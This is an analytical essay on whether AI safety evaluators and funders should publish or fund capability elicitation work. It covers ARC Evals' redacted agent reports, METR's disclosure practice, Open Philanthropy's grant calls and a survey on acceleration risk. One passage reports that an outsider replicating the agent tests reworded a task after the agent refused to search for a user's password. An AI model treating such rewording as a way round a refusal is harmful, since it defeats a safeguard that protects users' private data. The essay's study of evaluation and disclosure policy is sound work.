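ARC Evals had reason to worry, because AutoGPT's developer had said he was inspired by a description of the group's earlier tests in a document OpenAI released with GPT-4. ARC Evals thought somebody would soon have built such a program anyway, partly because LangChain's developers had started independently and earlier. Withholding transcripts would keep the details of the tests private, but people could still get the idea from a description, as AutoGPT's developer apparently did.

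The team's best guess was that publishing more would have reduced risk overall. It broadly agreed with Christiano's arguments, though its staff had differing opinions and were less confident on average. It also guessed that most stakeholders would have approved. It still withheld the material because some people who had checked a draft for risks had significant concerns, there had been little public discussion, and its own analysis was at an early stage. At the start of 2023, its default was already not to publish capabilities or techniques it discovered, and it planned to have a board of people less attached to the project check its reasoning.

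Other evaluation researchers could ask for the redacted material, and the team planned to share some of it with AI companies and policymakers. These companies could best use a list of weaknesses to build a better agent, although they probably knew most of it already. The redactions therefore mainly kept details from hobbyists and small firms.

Even that protection was weak. *Reproducing ARC Evals' recent report on language model agents* describes a similar agent that one outsider wrote using GPT-4, a command line and a web browser. It completed every task that ARC Evals' agents had completed. It also created a Bitcoin wallet, which theirs had not done, and partly succeeded at counting the dogs in a picture. It did worse on one task, setting up an open-source language model on a rented server. The replication was not exact, because the outsider skipped three of the hardest tasks and reworded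 another after the agent refused to search for a user's password. Another reader reported that a public agent they had never used before completed a task involving unlisted email addresses in about 20 minutes.

The redactions did not last long either. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment et al., 2023), a version of the report released in December 2023, prints the prompts and links to full transcripts. It refers to the August version as the "original, more redacted version". The agents' code stayed private, but within about five months the team had published much of what Christiano wanted it to share.

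### What METR withholds now

METR now publishes its guidelines for eliciting capabilities, an example of a complete test procedure, a suite of tasks and its measurements of how much post-training helps. It has also released some of its testing software and the code for a modular agent. METR says its purpose is to publish research and assessments so that the public, governments and companies can make informed decisions. This practice is much closer to Christiano's position than to the default of early 2023.

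METR still withholds some information, but for other reasons. METR's Lucas Sato listed what was redacted from its public report on GPT-5. The redactions covered details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR had given OpenAI. Sato said that none of them affected the report's conclusions or tone, and that this kind of review was reasonable for a public report that wasn't meant as formal oversight. None of the listed items is a scaffold or a prompting method, and they look more like information a company would want to protect than information that would help outsiders build agents.

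When somebody asked METR how it would keep solutions to its tasks out of the training data of future models, the team said it probably wouldn't release full details of all the tasks, but might share them privately with researchers. A model's score means little if it has trained on the answers, so even a group with no worries about acceleration would have reason to withhold task details.

### Publication rules at AI companies

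Companies that build models have also had to decide what to publish. In *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues studied how biologists, cybersecurity researchers and nuclear scientists handle dangerous findings, and drew up advice for AI companies. They recommend a review board with members from the safety and security teams, and a questionnaire about catastrophic risks to complete before publishing anything. They also suggest storing date-stamped findings in private repositories, which would presumably let researchers prove they had an idea first without releasing it.

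One of their arguments supports what ARC Evals did. When the effects of publishing are very uncertain, it makes sense to wait, because a group can always publish later but can't take a finding back. However, policymakers lack the information in the meantime, and publishing later doesn't make up for the delay. Christiano thought information about capabilities would do the most good over the next few years. The argument for waiting is strongest for details that help builders without informing policymakers, such as the exact wording of a prompt.

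Wasil and colleagues also report a 2023 statement by Anthropic that it rarely publishes capabilities work because it doesn't want to speed up AI progress. This policy covers elicitation only if elicitation counts as capabilities research. Anthropic seems not to apply it to elicitation in general, since it sells Claude Code, a scaffold anyone can use, and publishes advice for customers on writing prompts and building agents. It may still be reluctant to publish training methods, but it also has commercial reasons to keep those secret, so its silence about them is weak evidence that it is concerned about acceleration.

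Conjecture, the company Alfour co-founded, published an internal policy on hazardous information in 2022. It classifies projects as secret, private or public, depending on who may know about them. These categories can apply to a prompt as easily as to a training method, which fits Alfour's view of elicitation. Someone still has to make the difficult judgment of which category a project belongs in.

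### The survey on funding measurement

While ARC Evals was deciding what to publish, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy was deciding whether to fund similar work. She wanted to invite proposals for measuring what language models, and systems built from them, could do in the real world. She expected this to bring superhuman AI closer, because good measurements might reveal commercial uses and attract investment, or help researchers improve their designs and training faster. She thought the benefits were larger, because the results could convince people that powerful AI was near, if it was, and make it possible to tie precautions to what models can do.

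Ajeya Cotra was worried about the "unilateralist's curse", which arises when any one of several people can take an action that affects everybody. Suppose ten funders each consider a harmful project, and each independently has a 10% chance of mistakenly judging it beneficial. The chance that at least one of them funds it is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. Cotra therefore asked her peers first, and her *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs to study* (RFPs are requests for proposals) reports their answers.

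She wrote to 47 fairly senior people who had worked full-time for several years on reducing existential risk from AI, and asked them to reply by 8 September 2023. She tried to include academics, company staff, policy specialists and people from MIRI. Thirty replied. Seventeen of them let her publish their names, including Christiano, Soares, the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. The main question was whether the call for proposals would do more good than harm, leaving aside what else the money could buy:

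| Answer | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Positive | 11 |
| Lean positive | 14 |
| No idea | 4 |
| Lean negative | 1 |
| Negative | 0 |

Their first reactions had been less favourable. Sixteen liked the idea at once, 11 felt torn, and the other three either disliked it or had no particular instinct. So at least nine people who hadn't liked it immediately must have ended up positive or leaning that way. Most said they relied on their own judgement, and 25 rated their independence from other people's opinions at 4 or 5 out of 5.

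The respondents were less certain than the table suggests. Cotra asked them to rate their confidence relative to how confident they usually are about disputed questions of AI strategy. She said someone who never goes much above 55% on such questions should choose the strongest answer at 55%. A "Positive" vote could therefore come from someone who thought the call only slightly more likely to help than to harm. Daniel Kokotajlo, who voted "Positive", wrote that he was not confident the project was good overall, only about as confident as he ever gets. He also saw a 50% chance that Cotra had something better to do with her time.

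Jonathan Uesato was also positive, but he was even more confident in tests for dangerous capabilities. He thought these tests were more focused on safety, less open to conflicting interpretations and less likely to advance AI in general. Soares was among those who had no idea, and he doubted that anyone would act well on the results.

### How much the survey settles

One reader objected that an independent party should have designed and run the survey. Cotra was a senior officer at a foundation with great influence over funding for AI safety. She chose the recipients herself, and her email began by saying what she wanted to launch. She also knew who the respondents were, though 13 of the 30 kept their names from the public. The reader took no position on the calls.

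The objection is a good one. People who might someday apply to Open Philanthropy for money had a reason not to tell its officer that her project was harmful, and she had already given them her own answer in the email. How many votes this changed is unknown. Some respondents were willing to criticise, since Soares and Oliver Habryka let her publish their doubts under their own names, but they may be unusual.

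The 17 people who didn't reply matter less than how Cotra chose the 47 she asked. Even if all 17 had been opposed, the 25 favourable answers would still have been 53% of the total. Cotra hoped that a lopsided result would hold up under different ways of choosing whom to include. Only one person leaned negative, so the two sides would be equal only if she had left out about two dozen opponents. She invited respondents to suggest people or schools of thought she had missed, and none did.

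Cotra was married to Christiano, who wrote the essay that made the public case for this kind of work and was one of the survey's respondents. She disclosed the marriage and said it made ARC Evals ineligible for the money. This addresses the risk of favouritism in the grants, but not how much the people involved had influenced each other's views. ARC Evals also cited Christiano's essay when it explained its best guess about publication. The team's opinion and the survey result are therefore less independent than they look.

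The two groups also used different rules. ARC Evals believed that a majority would approve of publishing more in August, but held back because some reviewers objected, in effect giving them a veto. Cotra asked whether a majority would want to stop her, and went ahead. If she had given a few worried people a veto, the calls might never have opened. The difference is partly justified, because a funder can end a programme that goes badly, while a published transcript stays public.

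### Habryka's line at a million dollars

Habryka leaned positive, but his answer depended on how much research into "frontier agency" the call would fund or encourage. He thought it would be bad if it funded a $5 million run to train frontier language models on a large variety of game environments, but probably good overall if it funded smaller fine-tuning runs costing less than about $1 million.

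The two examples differ in what the training might produce, as well as in cost. Training on many games is a way to produce a general agent, and in his debate with Christiano that year, Habryka expected dangerous agents to come from this sort of training. A small fine-tuning run might only teach a model to follow instructions well enough to take a test. Habryka may have been using cost as a quick way to tell the two kinds of training apart. If so, he should worry more about a $900,000 run on game environments than about a $2 million run that only prepared a model for a biology test.

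Cost could still matter in its own right, because it affects whether someone else would do the same work anyway. Many universities, start-ups and hobbyists can afford a cheap run, so somebody will probably do it soon whoever funds it. Funding an expensive run is more likely to produce something new, because few organisations can pay for one.

A limit set in dollars, however, may need to change over time, and the direction depends on the worry behind it. If the worry is about keeping up with leading companies, the limit could rise, because a fixed sum becomes a smaller share of the cost of training as leading models grow. If the worry is about what a training run can achieve, the limit should fall as training becomes more efficient. At the threefold yearly gain in efficiency that MIRI's researchers assume, and with the price of computing unchanged, a result that cost $5 million in 2023 would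 have cost about $560,000 two years later. Work that Habryka considered bad would then have fallen under his limit without becoming any safer.

Cost is also little help in judging cheap discoveries. Step-by-step prompting cost nothing to find, and Cai and colleagues used 20 worked solutions at a time to extend what their models could solve. Habryka was discussing training runs and didn't propose his figures as a test for prompts or scaffolds. His figures also don't cover the indirect effect he mentioned. A $500,000 benchmark is well under the line, but a company might spend $5 million training a model to do well on it.

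A funder can at least see a project's cost in its budget, whereas nobody can directly see its effect on when AGI arrives. A spending limit therefore works reasonably well as a trigger for closer questions, such as which model the team will train, on what tasks, and who will receive the weights.

Habryka was more confident that AI should be slowed down than he was about most of his views, which makes his support for Cotra's call more significant. He guessed that ordinary interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside models, did more good than harm, but he was less sure of this than of Cotra's call. Many people count interpretability as a safety field without questioning it.

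### What Open Philanthropy paid for

The draft that the respondents judged became two calls for proposals, which Cotra (2023) announced that November in *Two New Requests for Proposals*. One was for benchmarks that test language model agents, and the other for different ways of studying and forecasting the effects of language models.

For the first, Open Philanthropy offered grants of $0.3 million to $3 million, a range that includes Habryka's lower figure. Each benchmark had to come with results from at least one agent, so every grantee had to do some elicitation. But the foundation excluded projects that mainly aimed to improve agent design, and its examples included ReAct, Reflexion and Toolformer. It acknowledged that grantees might incidentally improve on existing agents while setting up their tests.

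The slides for an online briefing, *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs*, apply the exclusion to both calls, ruling out projects "to construct more capable LLM agents or tools". The exclusions may mostly reflect a wish to concentrate on measurement, rather than a judgement that such projects are harmful. Open Philanthropy also excluded tests of whether models refuse harmful requests, measurements of models' values, and tools to help doctors or translators, none of which is generally considered dangerous.

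The foundation acknowledged that the benchmarks might speed up dangerous AI, and judged that the benefits outweighed the risk. It asked for tests with realistic and important tasks, on which scores would rise gradually as agents improved. These features help forecasters, and they also help developers, because a test that gives partial credit shows whether a small change to an agent has worked. The presenter of the slides said that a team could sometimes reduce the risk by not releasing its benchmark, but personally thought that for most benchmarks, agreement about capabilities and better governance were worth the acceleration.

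Open Philanthropy closed the benchmark call in July 2024, after granting $25 million. It says that by early 2025, British and American government institutes had used several of the resulting benchmarks to test leading models before release. That is some of the benefit Cotra had hoped for. She also predicted that the work would bring superhuman AI closer, which is much harder to check because nobody knows how fast AI would have advanced without the grants.

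### From measuring agents to improving them

In 2025, Open Philanthropy began offering direct funding for research on elicitation. Its new call offered $200,000 to $5 million per project and accepted expressions of interest until 1 April. One aim was to measure and predict how much models gain from prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning. Example questions included how quickly returns fall as testers put more effort into each technique, and which later improvements should lead people to retest a released model.

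Some of the suggestions come close to paying for better elicitation. The foundation was interested in bounties for beating the test scores that companies report, which would reward people for getting more out of a model than its developer reported. It also said it would be excited to see work on optimising prompts, because it wanted to find the upper limit of what leading models can do. The purpose was still measurement, since people might otherwise conclude from a company's low score that a model is harmless.

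Open Philanthropy wanted teams that build benchmarks to document their prompts, scaffolds and other enhancements clearly. This is good scientific practice and nearly the opposite of what ARC Evals did in August 2023. If the documentation is public, agent builders can use the same techniques. Open Philanthropy also invited guidance on how to keep developers from optimising for dangerous capabilities. In early 2023, ARC Evals had already worried that people might try to raise a score even if it explicitly measured something bad.

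The foundation is now called Coefficient Giving. It keeps the 2023 benchmark call on its website with a warning that some of the content may be outdated, so the call's exclusions may not reflect what the foundation would fund today.

The UK's AI Security Institute ran a bounty programme for evaluations and agent scaffolding aimed at extreme risks from advanced AI. Open Philanthropy listed the programme as closed by early 2025. A government that expects criminals or hostile states to build good scaffolds can use such scaffolds in its own testing, but they could also be used for other work.

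The conceptual-reasoning project now at Redwood Research goes further than any of these calls because it aims to improve models as well as measure them. Its team made this case for differential acceleration to donors on Manifund, a website for funding projects.

### Whether purpose or method matters more

If safety groups were simply more lenient about elicitation than about building models, they would accept a prompt or scaffold and refuse a training run, whatever each was for. That is not what their decisions look like:

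| Method | To measure a model | To make a model more useful |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and scaffolds | Open Philanthropy allowed them within benchmarks in 2023 and funded their study in 2025 | Open Philanthropy excluded projects like ReAct and Reflexion in 2023; the conceptual-reasoning project is an exception |
| Fine-tuning | Habryka accepted runs below about $1 million; Open Philanthropy funded its study in 2025 | Open Philanthropy excluded projects like Toolformer in 2023 |

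Whether the work is for evaluation matters more in these decisions than whether it changes a model's weights. ReAct and Reflexion get more from a model without changing its weights, while Toolformer fine-tunes a model to use tools, and Open Philanthropy excluded all three. Its 2025 call put prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning under a single heading. Safety groups are lenient mostly toward evaluation. Christiano similarly accepted better agents as a by-product of evaluation but not as a goal.

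Scale also matters. Habryka's condition shows that at least one supporter would have objected to a large enough training run, even under a call for better measurement. But none of these decisions is a clean comparison between a scaffold and a training run with the same purpose, cost and likely effect, so they can't show that method doesn't matter.

The most common justification is that an evaluator contributes little compared with everyone else. ARC Evals said in early 2023 that it needn't worry much as long as its work was not too large a fraction of what companies and the public were doing to enhance models, and it later cited LangChain to make a similar point. This justification is not enough on its own, because a typical academic paper on agent design is also a small part of the total, and the same argument would therefore excuse the projects that Open Philanthropy turned away. Evaluators'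 work differs in its expected benefit, which both ARC Evals and Cotra thought would come from people learning what models can do.

Once a scaffold is public, it helps someone building a product just as much whether its author meant to test a model or to sell one. A funder could extend the idea from the 2023 slides and ask grantees to keep unusually effective scaffolds private, as some already do with benchmarks. Other testers would then have to ask for access before they could check the results, as they did with ARC Evals' transcripts.
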